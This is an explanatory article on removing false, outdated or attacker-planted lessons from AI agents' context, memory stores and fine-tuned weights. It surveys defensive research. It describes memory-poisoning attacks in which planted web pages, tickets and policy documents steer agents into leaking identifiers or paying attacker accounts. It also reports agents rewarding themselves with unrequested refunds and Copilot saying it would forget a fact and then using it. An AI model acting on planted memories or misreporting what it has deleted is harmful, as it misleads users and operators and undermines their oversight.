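# Removing bad lessons from an AI agent's context, memory store and weights

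## Where an agent keeps what it learns, and what it means to take it back

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task over many steps. At each step, the model reads the text gathered so far, writes its next action (such as a reply, a search or a command to a tool) and gets the result back. Along the way, the agent learns things such as a customer's address, a rule about which requests need a manager's signature, or a trick that got a failing test to pass. Some of this turns out to be false or out of date, and attackers plant some of it. The operator then has to retract it, which means removing both the learned item and its influence on what the agent does later.

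How hard it is to retract an item depends mostly on where the agent keeps it. An agent can keep what it learns in the context of its current session, in a memory store outside the model, or in the model's weights. Surveys often sort agent memory by form instead. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes token-level memory (text), parametric memory (weights) and latent memory (internal computations). Location matters more for retraction, because removing a sentence from a running session requires different steps from removing it from a database.

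### Context

Context is everything the model reads in the current session: the operator's instructions, the conversation, tool results and any records the program has fetched from memory. Once the program appends an experience to this text, the experience can affect every later step, because the model computes each new word from the words before it. A web page the agent opened at step 10 is still part of the input at step 50.

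Context has a maximum length, and answers get worse as it fills, so agents compact it during long sessions. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a procedure in which the model writes a summary that replaces the older turns. A claim from an email can therefore stay in context, in the model's own wording, after the email is gone. OpenAI's equivalent feature returns an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning. The company does not intend for people to read it, so an operator who suspects that it contains a bad lesson has no text to search.

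Besides the text of an agent's context, the serving software stores a KV cache. As the model reads, it computes a pair of vectors, the key and the value, for each token (a word or part of a word) at each of its layers, and it uses these vectors when processing later tokens. Storing them saves the model from processing the same text again at every step. Because the vectors for one token depend on the tokens before it, the cached entry for a harmless sentence at step 60 may carry traces of a false claim at step 50. Those traces remain if the transcript is edited but the cache is left in place. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which reusing the cached state and recomputing it from the same visible text could lead to different decisions.

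When a session ends, the agent loses its context, except for anything the program has saved. A longer context window improves recall within a session but carries nothing over to the next one.

### Memory store

An agent's memory store is a database or set of files from which it can fetch saved records. The agent, or a program that watches it, writes these records during or after a task. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) distinguish two types of content. Trajectories record what the agent did and saw, along with the outcome. Abstractions are the rules, summaries and skills that a model infers from trajectories.

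Many current systems keep abstractions. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes one, ReasoningBank, which reflects on each finished attempt, successful or failed, and distils it into short lessons for later tasks. A skill goes further than a lesson because it is a procedure the agent can follow or run. The system in *FlowEvo* (2026) compiles workflows that pass a check into executable skills and keeps them in a skill bank.

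To find the right record, most stores use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The program computes an embedding for the new task, compares it with those of the stored records and copies the closest few into the context. Wang and colleagues put the whole path into two expressions, which in slightly simplified notation read:

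C = R(q, M ∪ S, B)

e ~ π_θ(· | q, C)

Here q is the new task, M the stored trajectories, S the stored abstractions and B a limit on how much to retrieve. R selects the context C, and the model, with weights θ, produces the actions e. A record in M or S affects an action only through C, so it has no effect until a task resembles it closely enough. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes state, the stored object, from reusable influence, its capacity to affect behaviour in a later context.

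A single item can also spread to several records. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces how a private fact may first appear in a raw conversation, then in a summary, then as an embedding in an index and then in a user profile. Each of the later records is a derived artifact, meaning anything the agent produced with the help of an earlier item. A derived artifact can carry more authority than its source. Chen and colleagues observe that the same content may be benign as passing context, unsafe as a lasting memory and critical once a workflow rule or skill contains it. For example, an agent would weigh a sentence in a customer's message before acting on it, but would follow the same sentence as an instruction if it were in the agent's own refund procedure.

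### Weights

Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that determine how a model turns the text before it into the next word. Many agents never change them; ReasoningBank and FlowEvo both leave them fixed. Other operators fine-tune, which means that they continue the model's training on new examples. For each batch of examples the training program computes a loss L, which measures how badly the model predicts the desired output, and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

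θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

with η setting the size of the step. The examples may come from the agent's own work. In one method that Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, examined, a single model alternates between proposing coding tasks and solving them, and trains on the results.

A lesson in the weights doesn't have to be retrieved, because the changed weights are used in every later computation, even in sessions where nobody mentions the subject. The lesson also has no single location, since one example changes many weights and thousands of other examples change the same ones. This makes weights the hardest of the three places to clean, and it makes a bad lesson hard to notice during training. Shao and colleagues found that safety scores fell after training on self-generated data in all the models they tested, although nobody had planted anything in the data.

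Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. Operators can use fewer resources by training an adapter, a small set of added weights, while the original weights stay frozen. A common design adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W, giving W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 16 hold about 131,000 in total. Detaching the adapter restores the original model, but it removes everything the adapter learned, including the good lessons. Operators also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment in training. "Checkpoint" can also mean a saved copy of a session's state.

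### Kinds of bad item

A bad item may be an accidental error. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) covers AgentDriver, a driving agent that uses earlier runs as examples for later ones, including any flawed runs that enter its memory. When the researchers added noise to the agent's starting memory, its performance dropped rapidly within 500 runs.

An outdated fact, by contrast, was correct when the agent learned it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Nobody tells the agent that the Seattle record is now wrong. In another example, a user who cycles to work reports a broken leg without mentioning the commute, but the old record is now a poor basis for planning this week's travel.

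A poisoned item is one that an attacker planted. The attacker may need very little access. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe an attack, eTAMP, that works through a web page the agent visits during ordinary work. The agent stores what it reads there, and the stored text can steer it in a later session.

A wrongly generalised lesson differs from other bad lessons because every experience behind it may be true. Shao and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that learns to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds to people who have not asked for them. They built 40 such test cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models of 2025 did what past feedback had rewarded, against the interests of the user or the business. Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MemEvoBench*, trace a related pattern to missing context, as when the memory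 records that a medicine relieved a headache but omits the contraindications.

These differences affect what the operator has to look for. A poisoned item has a source that the operator can find and block. An outdated fact stopped being true on some date, and decisions the agent based on it before then can stand. A wrong generalisation may have no faulty record behind it to delete. The refunds happened and the ratings were good, so the operator has to retract the rule the agent drew from them.

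### An invented case

In this invented case, a support agent reads a ticket at step 90 of a 120-step session. An attacker has added a false statement to the ticket, saying that refunds under $500 need no approval. The agent saves the statement as one record in its memory store, and the record feeds a summary and a refund skill. The operator also fine-tunes the model every night for 30 days. Twelve work logs that resulted from the false rule enter the training data on days 27 and 28.

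### The clean reference

The standard for a successful retraction is the clean reference: the agent as it would be had it never met the bad item. Yao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting Without Restarting*, give an exact version for a running session. They write the agent's state after step t as

R_t = F(R_{t−1}, o_t)

where o_t is what the agent observes at that step and F covers both the model's computation and the program around it. Now take the bad item z out of the observation in which it arrived, leave every other observation as it was, and apply F again from the start. The outcome is a second series of states, R_t^{−z}, which belongs to a twin that never saw z. A removal procedure U is exact if, at the last step T,

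U(R_T, z) = R_T^{−z}

If the model picks its words partly at random, the two agents' future behaviour must follow nearly the same probability distribution. The definition covers more than secrecy, because the twin cannot reveal z, has no plan that depends on it, and still has everything else it learned.

*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel definition for weights. The forget set is the training examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. The clean reference is the model that the same training procedure would produce from the retain set alone. Because training involves chance, exact removal means that the cleaned model and the retrained one have the same probability distribution. Matching answers on a list of prompts does not establish this. Retraining is often infeasible, so operators have to estimate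 how far the cleaned model is from a retrained model that doesn't exist. For a memory store, Xu and colleagues propose replaying the agent's history without the event.

In the refund case, the twin reads the same ticket without the inserted statement, so it has no record of the $500 rule and no skill that applies it. The twin would still have done the work recorded in the twelve logs, but with approvals, and would have trained on the logs of that work. A model retrained without the twelve logs is therefore only an approximation of the twin, though probably a close one. The standard changes slightly for an outdated fact, because the agent was right to hold it for a time. In that case, the twin is an agent that dropped the fact when it stopped being true. The standard covers only the agent's state, so meeting it does not recover money the company has already paid out.

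### Three weaker aims

Operators often check only that the record is gone, because that is the easiest thing to check. Yao and colleagues tested deleting the memory record on three sets of agent tasks. Leakage rates were between 0.86 and 1.00, exactly the same as with no deletion, because the running session still held summaries and other artifacts derived from the record. They used small open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but a more capable model would read the same summaries.

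A different aim is for the agent to stop stating the lesson. When Yao and colleagues instructed the agent to forget an item, the instruction appeared to work when tested with a single question, but six differently worded probes brought the item out every time. This is suppression, in which the model stops showing something that its state still contains. An agent can also act on a lesson it never states. After the researchers redacted the source text, the agent never produced the forbidden wording, yet in 80% of episodes it acted on a preference the user had revoked, because its own summary had restated the preference in other words. A support agent that never mentions the $500 rule but keeps paying refunds without approval would pass a test that checks only what the agent says.

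Residue is influence that survives an attempted removal. Xu and colleagues divide it into three kinds by how it appears. Content residue is still readable. Behavioural residue appears only in the agent's decisions, as with the revoked preference. Derivational residue lets someone reconstruct the item from summaries, skills or other artifacts.

The remaining aim is to tell the agent the correction, which adds a newer statement but leaves the old one in place. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the old statement affects a model's answers. The study used 74 questions whose answers had changed, and gave the model four numbered statements for each, with the instruction that higher numbers replace lower ones. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered every question correctly when the four statements were the current fact and three unrelated ones. When the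 obsolete version of the fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3, and all 50 new errors repeated the obsolete answer.

Some of that drop may come from the test material, because the corrections are fictitious. One says that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, so the model's general knowledge supported the old answer. The gap between the two models also suggests that stronger models cope better. But larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still struggled in *STALE*, which uses plausible everyday changes. Chao and colleagues asked each system whether the old belief still held, then asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and then requested help with something the change affected, without mentioning the change. The best model got 55.2% right overall. Systems often retrieved the newer evidence but failed to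 act on it.

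## Containing the damage and tracing what the bad item touched

Operators usually learn of a bad lesson from its effects, such as a refund that no manager approved. By then the agent may have copied the lesson into other records, and the next round of fine-tuning may train on them. So operators first freeze writes to the memory store and cancel scheduled fine-tuning. Next they find out whether the lesson is in the context, the memory store or the weights, and which item it started from. Then they trace everything the agent derived from that item, and withdraw all of it from use before repairing any of it.

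Suppose the operator in the refund case notices the problem on day 30. Cancelling that night's fine-tuning keeps new bad work logs out of the weights, and freezing writes to the memory store stops the agent from saving more summaries and skills based on the false rule. The operator also pauses the session instead of closing it, and copies the transcript, the store and the saved models, because the tests described below need them. The agent can still read from the store during the freeze, so it will keep retrieving the rule until the operator finds it. A person should approve every refund until then.

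### Why restarting or retraining leaves stored poison active

Restarting an agent clears only its context. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether malicious content from one session could cause harm in a later one, using 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The agent first met the malicious content during an ordinary task. In a later session, a normal user gave it a harmless task that the stored content could affect. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and in 50.3% the agent went on to recall it, act on it and cause the harm the case had specified. A restart would protect a real agent no better, though the agent would do harm in a smaller share of sessions because the planted memory would not be relevant to every task.

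Changing the model doesn't remove a stored record, but it is a common response because memory faults look like model faults. In *The Misattribution Gap*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) built a reporting system in which three agents shared one document store. They added documents written like company policy, which led the agents to put customer or patient identifiers in reports that should not have contained them. The share of outputs without such identifiers fell to 19.3% of its starting level within five sessions and was no better after twenty.

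The researchers then applied three existing methods for diagnosing agent failures from logs to 64 of these failures, all caused by a planted document. One method attributed all 64 to the model. Another attributed 32 to the model and 32 to the memory, and the third labeled every failure "memory_ambiguous". The paper's headline claim, that the attribution system blamed the model in all 64 failures, is therefore true of only one of the three methods. Still, an operator who followed any of them could easily have retrained the model and left the document in place.

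Ahad and colleagues argue that better log analysis would not show whether the memory store or the training was at fault, because a badly trained model with a clean store could have produced the same logs. This limit applies to an operator who can only read the logs, not to one who can remove the document and run the task again.

Errors can also begin outside memory. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) examined 467 wrong answers from an assistant that remembers conversations and images. They replaced the output of each stage (writing a record, updating it, retrieving it, answering) with a correct one and checked whether the final answer became correct. This let them trace 394 of the errors to a stage. Of those, 62% began in memory (34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating). The other 38% began in the answer stage, where the model had the evidence it needed but still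 answered wrongly.

### Finding which place holds the lesson

The same kind of substitution can show whether the lesson is in the context, the store or the weights. The operator starts a new session and repeats the task that went wrong. If the agent now behaves correctly, the lesson was in the old session's context. If not, the operator repeats the task with an empty memory store and, if the problem remains, with an earlier model as well. Each run should use a test copy of the refund system so that the agent pays out no money. The operator should repeat each test several times because the model's choices are partly random.

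This sequence works when the lesson is in one place. In the refund case it is in all three, so the agent may keep skipping approvals until the operator has replaced the context, the store and the model. The last replacement would then appear to have fixed the problem, and the operator might clean only the weights. It is safer to start from a combination in which everything is clean and put back one suspect place at a time:

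| Context | Memory store | Model | Meaning if the agent still skips approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session | Copy from before the ticket | Day 26 | The cause is elsewhere, such as the instructions or a tool |
| Paused session | Copy from before the ticket | Day 26 | The context holds the lesson |
| New session | Current | Day 26 | The store holds the lesson |
| New session | Copy from before the ticket | Day 30 | The weights hold the lesson |

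An old copy of the store is better than an empty one for this purpose. An empty store also lacks the genuine approval rule, so the agent might skip approvals because it doesn't know about them. The run with the paused session tests only the session's text, because the day 26 model can't reuse a KV cache that another model computed and has to process the transcript from scratch.

### Finding the bad item in a memory store

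Sometimes the operator already knows the root item, for example because a customer has pointed to the altered ticket. Otherwise the operator has to search for it, and reading the records may not help. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline-booking agent that retrieves five memories before paying for a flight. One memory that looks suspicious has no effect, while an attacker's payment address sits in another that looks routine. The only way to tell them apart is to neutralise each memory and watch what the agent does.

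Ahad and colleagues turned this idea into a simple search. Their program removes one record at a time, starting with those that agents retrieve most often, and reruns the whole system. If the harm continues, it puts the record back. The first removal that ends the harm identifies the cause. The program found the planted document in 21 of the 24 attack scenarios where the harm could be reproduced, and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. A forensic tool that judged documents by their content found none of the planted ones. In the three scenarios the search missed, one model kept producing patient identifiers even without the document, apparently because clinical vocabulary had built up in its earlier outputs.

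Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, give each record a score instead of stopping at the first success. For a harmful output y to a request q, the influence of record m is

influence(m) = h(q, y) − h(q, y₋ₘ)

where y₋ₘ is the output when the agent repeats the request without m, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 otherwise. The program adds up these scores over all the harmful events it knows of. It also compares records with similar ones across the store and gives a high anomaly score to those that contradict their neighbours. A weighted sum of the two scores ranks the records for removal.

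The researchers tested MemAudit on an attack that plants records through ordinary requests. With GPT-4o, MemAudit cut the attack's success rate from 70% to 0% in question answering, and from 83.3% to 0% for a shopping agent that the attack had steered towards one company's product. Deleting the same number of records at random did not lower the success rate. When MemAudit used only one of its two scores, the attack still succeeded in 28% to 50% of cases, depending on the task and model. The result also depended on how the two scores were weighted. The success rate fell to 0% with 60% of the weight on influence, but in question answering with GPT-4o it was 34% with a weight of 40% and 29% with a weight of 80%. An operator cannot tune that weight in advance for an unfamiliar attack, and should expect a less complete result.

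MemAudit also stopped working once poisoned records made up about a quarter of the store. At 20%, removal eliminated the attack on GPT-4o in question answering, but the attack still succeeded 60% of the time at 25% and 90% of the time at 50%. When many records support the same false claim, the agent can find that claim without any one of them, so each gets a low influence score. The records also agree with one another, so they no longer stand out as contradictions.

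A single bad item can cause the same difficulty once the agent has derived other items from it. If the operator in the refund case removes only the original record, the agent still has the summary and the skill, so it still pays without approval. The formula then gives 1 − 1 = 0, and the record would appear to have had no effect even though it started the problem. The operator can avoid this by removing the record together with everything derived from it, but that requires a list of those items.

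Replays also take a lot of compute, because testing five memories means running the rest of the task five more times. DriftGuard runs replays in advance. For each retrieved memory in a set of past tasks, it continues the task twice from the same saved state, once with the memory unchanged and once with the suspicious part rewritten. It records whether the next action changed, whether an attack or a rule violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded. Pan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to predict these results from the information available to the agent before it acts.

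On three sets of attacks, this model scored a random harmful memory above a random harmless one 77% to 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When set to wrongly flag 10% of the harmless memories, it caught 48% to 73% of the harmful ones. Using it to find and rewrite suspect memories added 1.52 seconds per task, while direct replay took about 20 times as long. DriftGuard is therefore a reasonable way to decide which records to replay first, but it misses too many harmful memories to rule out harm when it flags nothing. Because it learned from tests that changed one memory at a time, it can also miss harm that several memories cause together.

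### Tracing behaviour to training examples

If the tests point to the weights, the operator needs to know which training examples taught the lesson. Removing one example and repeating the task would mean retraining the model each time. Influence functions estimate the result instead. In simplified form, the influence of a training example on an unwanted output is

I = g_outputᵀ H⁻¹ g_example

Each g is a gradient, a list of numbers giving how the loss on that output or example changes as each weight changes. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves in different directions. A large positive value of I means training on the example pushed the weights towards the unwanted output.

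Plain influence scores often fail to pick out poisoned examples in large networks. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) improved on them by measuring how the scores change. The method needs one image that a poisoned classifier gets wrong, which it relabels at random and blurs, rotates or recolours to break the connection the attacker created. The influence of poisoned training images then drops under nearly every alteration, while that of clean images shows no steady pattern. After the researchers retrained without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six combinations of three attacks and two datasets. The next best methods did so in three.

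Most of the flagged images were clean. Precision, the share of flagged images that were poisoned, ranged from 2% to 37%. In one test the method caught all 500 poisoned images at a precision of 13.3%, so it flagged about 3,800 of the 50,000 images in the training set. Throwing out the clean images barely reduced accuracy on normal images in that setting. In another test the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, but removing those ended the attack, while removing the other 80.6% had no effect on it. A search for the cause of a behaviour can therefore succeed without finding every poisoned example.

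Those experiments used small image classifiers. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) dropped H for language models and compared gradients directly, using only the last four blocks of the network. They studied models that had trained on insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, and tested whether the gradients of these answers were more similar to the gradients of the 6,000 insecure code examples than to those of 6,000 secure ones. The probability that an insecure example had a higher similarity score than a secure one was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model.

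The method is now fast enough, processing 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors, but it is not accurate enough. At an accuracy score of 0.865, a bad example among 10,000 clean ones would on average rank below 1,350 of them, and at 0.604 it would rank below 3,960. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) deals with this by using influence only to shortlist the top 20% of examples, which a second filter then checks for meaning. The scores should also come from the model the operator wants to clean, because *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that different models learn the most misalignment from different examples. To confirm a ranking, *Concept Influence* (2026) retrains without the highest-scoring examples and measures the unwanted trait again.

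If the agent's software recorded which skill each job used, the operator can look up the twelve refund logs. The methods above are a fallback for when it didn't.

### The provenance graph and the affected set

A provenance graph is a record of which items the agent used to produce which others. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, draw an arrow from one item to another when the agent produced the second with the help of the first. Two records that merely resemble each other get no such arrow. If F is the set of root items, the affected set is

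C(F) = Reach(F)

which means the roots and everything that someone could get to from them by following arrows. In the refund case, with the graph extended to training data and weights, the arrows are:

- false statement in the ticket → memory record
- memory record → summary and refund skill
- refund skill → twelve work logs
- twelve work logs → weights from day 27 onwards

The set also includes the text the agent wrote after step 90 of the session and the cached computations for that text. It includes the weights from days 29 and 30 as well, even though no bad logs arrived on those days, because each night's training started from the previous night's model.

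The root of the trace should be the inserted statement, which requires software that can track parts of a document separately. An operator who starts from the memory record will miss the paused session, in which the agent can read the ticket and save the false rule again. Starting from the whole ticket would include the customer's name, order number and actual complaint in the trace.

Reachability overstates the damage. Suppose the agent read the summary while answering a question about delivery times. The answer is in the affected set, though it would probably have been the same without the false rule. How much the set overstates the damage depends on what the software counts as use. If it links each new record to everything in the context at the time, one bad item can soon reach most of the store. If it links each record only to the sources the agent cites, it will miss influences the agent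 didn't mention. Ahad and colleagues found 6 cases out of 65 in which an agent followed the planted document without citing it in its reasoning.

The links also have to outlast the session. One earlier defence against planted documents kept its labels for untrusted sources only in the session's working state. In tests by Ahad and colleagues, it lost the label when the session ended in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. Their own version stored the label with the document and cleaned labelled text on retrieval, and it blocked the attack in 107 of the 110 cases. However, if an agent summarised an untrusted document, the system would label the summary as trusted, which breaks the link needed to trace the summary to its source.

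### Withdrawing everything before repairing anything

Once the operator has the affected set, the agent should immediately stop using every item in it. Zhao and colleagues call this a withdrawal barrier. The system keeps the items so it can inspect them and later rebuild the useful ones, but it no longer gives them to the agent. Each item stays withdrawn until a checked replacement is ready.

Repairing items one by one while the agent works has two problems. The agent can use an unrepaired item and save something new based on it, which adds to the items that need repair. Someone can also repair one item using another that is still bad, for example by rebuilding the refund skill from a summary that still contains the $500 rule.

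The MemoRepair tests used records of agents calling tools and working across several sessions. Without a barrier to withdraw them, all the affected items stayed usable during repair. Repair without the barrier took 0.52 times as long, so the barrier nearly doubled the repair time, and the agent had to do without the withdrawn items throughout.

For the support agent, withdrawal means taking the record, summary and skill out of retrieval, keeping the twelve logs out of training, leaving the session paused and serving customers with the day 26 model. That model lacks everything good the agent learned from day 27 onwards, and without the skill someone else has to handle refunds. These losses are temporary, but refunds paid while the bad items stay in use may be impossible to recover.

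### Why a few missing links matter so much

A barrier holds back only what the provenance graph can reach. Zhao and colleagues deleted small shares of the links and counted the affected items that stayed in service after the repair:

| Links lost | Affected items still in service | Prediction for a chain of 19 links |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
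| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

The amplification comes from chains. If an item is n links away from the root and there is only one path to it, the search finds it only if every link on the path survives. When each link has an independent probability p of being missing, the probability of losing the item is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For small p this is roughly n times p, so even a small loss adds up over a long chain. The last column of the table uses n = 19, a fitted value rather than a measured length, which matches the four results fairly well. A real graph has short chains, long chains and items with several paths. The search is less likely to miss an item with several paths, because every path would need to have a gap.

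A missing link does the most harm near the root. If the software failed to record that the refund skill came from the false record, the search would find the record and the summary but miss the skill, all twelve logs and the weights. In practice, links may not go missing at random. A summarising program that never records its sources breaks every chain that passes through it, even if the rest of the system keeps perfect records.

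The operator can check for missed copies of the false rule by searching the store for other wordings of it and by repeating the original task after the withdrawal. If the agent still pays a refund without approval, the lesson remains in something the agent can reach, and the operator can repeat the search methods described above on what is left.

### What no retraction undoes

Some effects of a bad lesson are outside the agent. Chen, Xie and colleagues describe a supplier document with payment instructions valid only until June 30. The agent saves the instructions without the expiry date and on July 13 uses them to pay an invoice into an obsolete account. Deleting the rule on July 1 would have prevented this payment, but deleting it on July 14 only prevents later ones and doesn't recover the money.

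Messages, purchases, deleted files and disclosed passwords call for compensating actions, new actions that make up for earlier ones without erasing them. A company can ask for its money back, send a correction or change a password. But the recipient may refuse to return the money, and people may have read the first message before the correction arrives.

The provenance graph helps here too if it includes the agent's calls to outside systems. The operator can then list every refund that the agent paid while using an affected item. A manager would have approved some of them anyway, and those need no correction. For the rest, the operator needs to decide whether to recover the money or accept the loss. This review should start as soon as the withdrawal is complete, without waiting for repairs to the agent, because payments get harder to reverse over time.

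The agent can also relearn the same lesson from the outside effects. After the operator removes the false rule, the customers' payment histories still correctly show refunds under $500 without approval. An agent that reads enough of these entries could conclude that small refunds need no approval. Marking each one in the payment system as an error gives the agent the missing context and leaves the financial record intact.

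## Deleting or correcting records in a memory store

Withdrawing a record is temporary, so after tracing the damage, the operator has to decide what to do with each one permanently. They can erase it, mark it invalid, overwrite it with a correction, keep it in quarantine, or rank it lower so the agent retrieves it less often. The choice depends mostly on whether the operator must delete the text or only stop the agent from acting on it.

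| Action | Can the agent still retrieve the old text? | Does the old text still exist? | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase | No | Only in copies the operator missed | Private information |
| Mark invalid | Not in searches for current facts | Yes | Outdated facts |
| Overwrite | No | Only in version history | Errors with a known correction |
| Quarantine | No | Yes, out of the agent's reach | Poison under investigation |
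| Lower the weight | Less often | Yes | Suspicious but unconfirmed records |

A user who asks an assistant to forget a diagnosis wants the text erased. But erasing an outdated fact destroys useful history, because someone may later ask why the agent sent a parcel to the user's old address. *Defending Agent Memory Against Poisoning* (Chalef, 2026) describes how the commercial memory system Zep keeps that history. Each fact has four timestamps. Two record when the fact became true and when it stopped being true, and the other two record when Zep learned of each change. If a user moved out of Seattle on June 1 but only mentioned it on June 20, the timestamps show that sending a parcel there on June 10 was a reasonable mistake. Marking a fact invalid works only if every search checks the marker, since an obsolete statement that reaches the context can still mislead the model.

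A poisoned record is evidence, so the operator should quarantine it first and erase it after the investigation. In Zep, the operator can change a label on the source, and searches that filter by that label stop returning facts derived from that source. But if an attacker's claim contradicts a genuine fact, Zep marks the genuine fact invalid. Deleting the attacker's message doesn't reverse this, so someone has to reset the fact's timestamps by hand. In a store that overwrites old values, the genuine fact may survive only in a backup.

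Overwriting suits a simple mistake, such as a wrong house number, because it leaves no old record to contradict the new one. But it changes only the record the operator edits, so a copy that is worded differently keeps the old value.

### Erasing a record and its copies

A stored memory usually consists of the text, its embedding and an entry in a search index. If the operator edits the text but doesn't recompute the embedding, searches still find the record by its old meaning. The agent then reads only the corrected text, but someone with access to the old embedding can sometimes reconstruct part of the original text.

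Many indexes speed up searches by linking each embedding to its nearest neighbours, so the search program can follow these links instead of comparing the query with every record. Removing an entry would break routes to other entries, so the software often marks it as deleted, leaves it out of results and removes it during a later clean-up. The marker is enough for a poisoned or outdated record, but the operator should also run the clean-up if the record contains private information.

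Copies of a deleted record can exist elsewhere. The agent may have saved the same fact twice in different words, and a cache may hold an answer that the program reuses for similar questions. Logs and backups hold older copies, and restoring a backup brings back every record deleted since it was made. The operator can keep a list of deleted record numbers, without the text, and repeat the deletions after each restore.

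Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, measured how far a deletion has to reach. They placed random codes such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829 in past conversations, let the memory system store and summarise them, and then tried five ways of deleting a code:

1. Change nothing, as a control.
2. Remove the code from the original text, leaving the embedding and the summary alone.
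3. Remove it from the original text, recompute the embedding and write the summary again from the clean text.
4. Remove it from the originals and summaries, recompute all the embeddings and drop any record left empty.
5. Replace it everywhere with a redaction marker and recompute the embeddings.

After each deletion they tried to get the code out of the agent, using direct questions, indirect questions and instructions posing as a developer's. Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of codes they recovered, worked out separately for original records and summaries. The worse of the two counts:

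FRS_worst = max(FRS_original, FRS_summary)

When the memory system stored summaries of key facts, deleting only the original text left the score for Gemma 3 12B at 0.21 and moved the score for GPT-4o-mini from 0.20 to 0.22. All three of the more thorough methods brought the score to zero on both models. The starting scores were low because summarising had already dropped most of the codes. When the system stored the original text without summaries, the starting scores were 0.79 for Gemma and 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

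The deletion tests used only 50 conversations and removed random codes, which are easier to remove than lessons. A program can find every exact copy of a code, and no model could guess the code from a redaction marker. A false rule can appear in many wordings, and a model might well guess the missing text in "refunds under $500 need no [REDACTED]".

### What deletion removes in current products

Deleted facts also reappear in consumer products. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) gives an example in which a user removed a fact from Microsoft Copilot's saved memories and asked Copilot to forget it. Copilot said it would not keep the information, then used it in a later reply because the fact was still in the chat history. ChatGPT also mentioned a fact that the user had asked it to forget. In Gemini, the user deleted the messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies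 still showed where the user lived.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as it stood in late October 2026, deleting a saved memory stops ChatGPT from using it for personalisation but leaves mentions of the fact in past chats. Deleting the chat doesn't delete the saved memory. OpenAI tells users to delete both, and to remove the fact from the memory summary, archived chats, files and connected apps. A separate option, "Don't mention this again", reduces references to a fact but keeps its source, so it suppresses the fact rather than deleting it. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. It lists version history among the controls on some plans but doesn't explain whether restoring an old version brings back a deleted memory.

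Anthropic recently changed how deleting a chat in its Claude app affects memory. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that in the older version of memory, which some business customers still had in August 2026, deleting a conversation also removed it from the memory summary. In the new version, memories generated from a deleted conversation stay until the user deletes them one by one, so a user accustomed to the old behaviour could easily leave them in place. Resetting the whole memory is permanent. Anthropic removes a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from its back-end systems within 30 days.

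Developers who build agents on Anthropic's platform get finer control, because they can make a deletion conditional on the memory's current content. If another agent has since changed the memory, the command fails, which protects a correction that someone has just saved. The platform also saves a new version each time a memory changes, and Anthropic's *Delete a Memory* warns that deleting the memory doesn't delete these versions.

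Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* says that developers can roll back to an earlier version or redact content from the history. The technology site i-SCOOP reported in April 2026 that the platform had no restore command, so a developer had to fetch the old version and write its content back. Anthropic kept versions for 30 days, and recent ones for longer. Redaction removed the content of an old version but kept the record of who changed what and when. If a record is poisoned, the operator can use the history to see what the record replaced. Removing a private record takes an extra step because its text stays in the history until someone redacts it.

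Users can't delete every copy. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. Google disconnects these chats from the user's account before reviewers see them. It also uses reviewed chats to improve its models, so a deleted chat may still influence them.

### Deleting the replies that depend on a message

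Ohrimenko's Gemini example shows why an operator can't just search for a fact and delete the matching messages. A reply that recommends a run along the Seine shares few words with "I live in Paris" but still reveals the city. Her system, DeLLM, records which earlier messages were in the model's context when it wrote each reply and treats the reply as derived from all of them. When DeLLM deletes a message, it also deletes everything derived from it.

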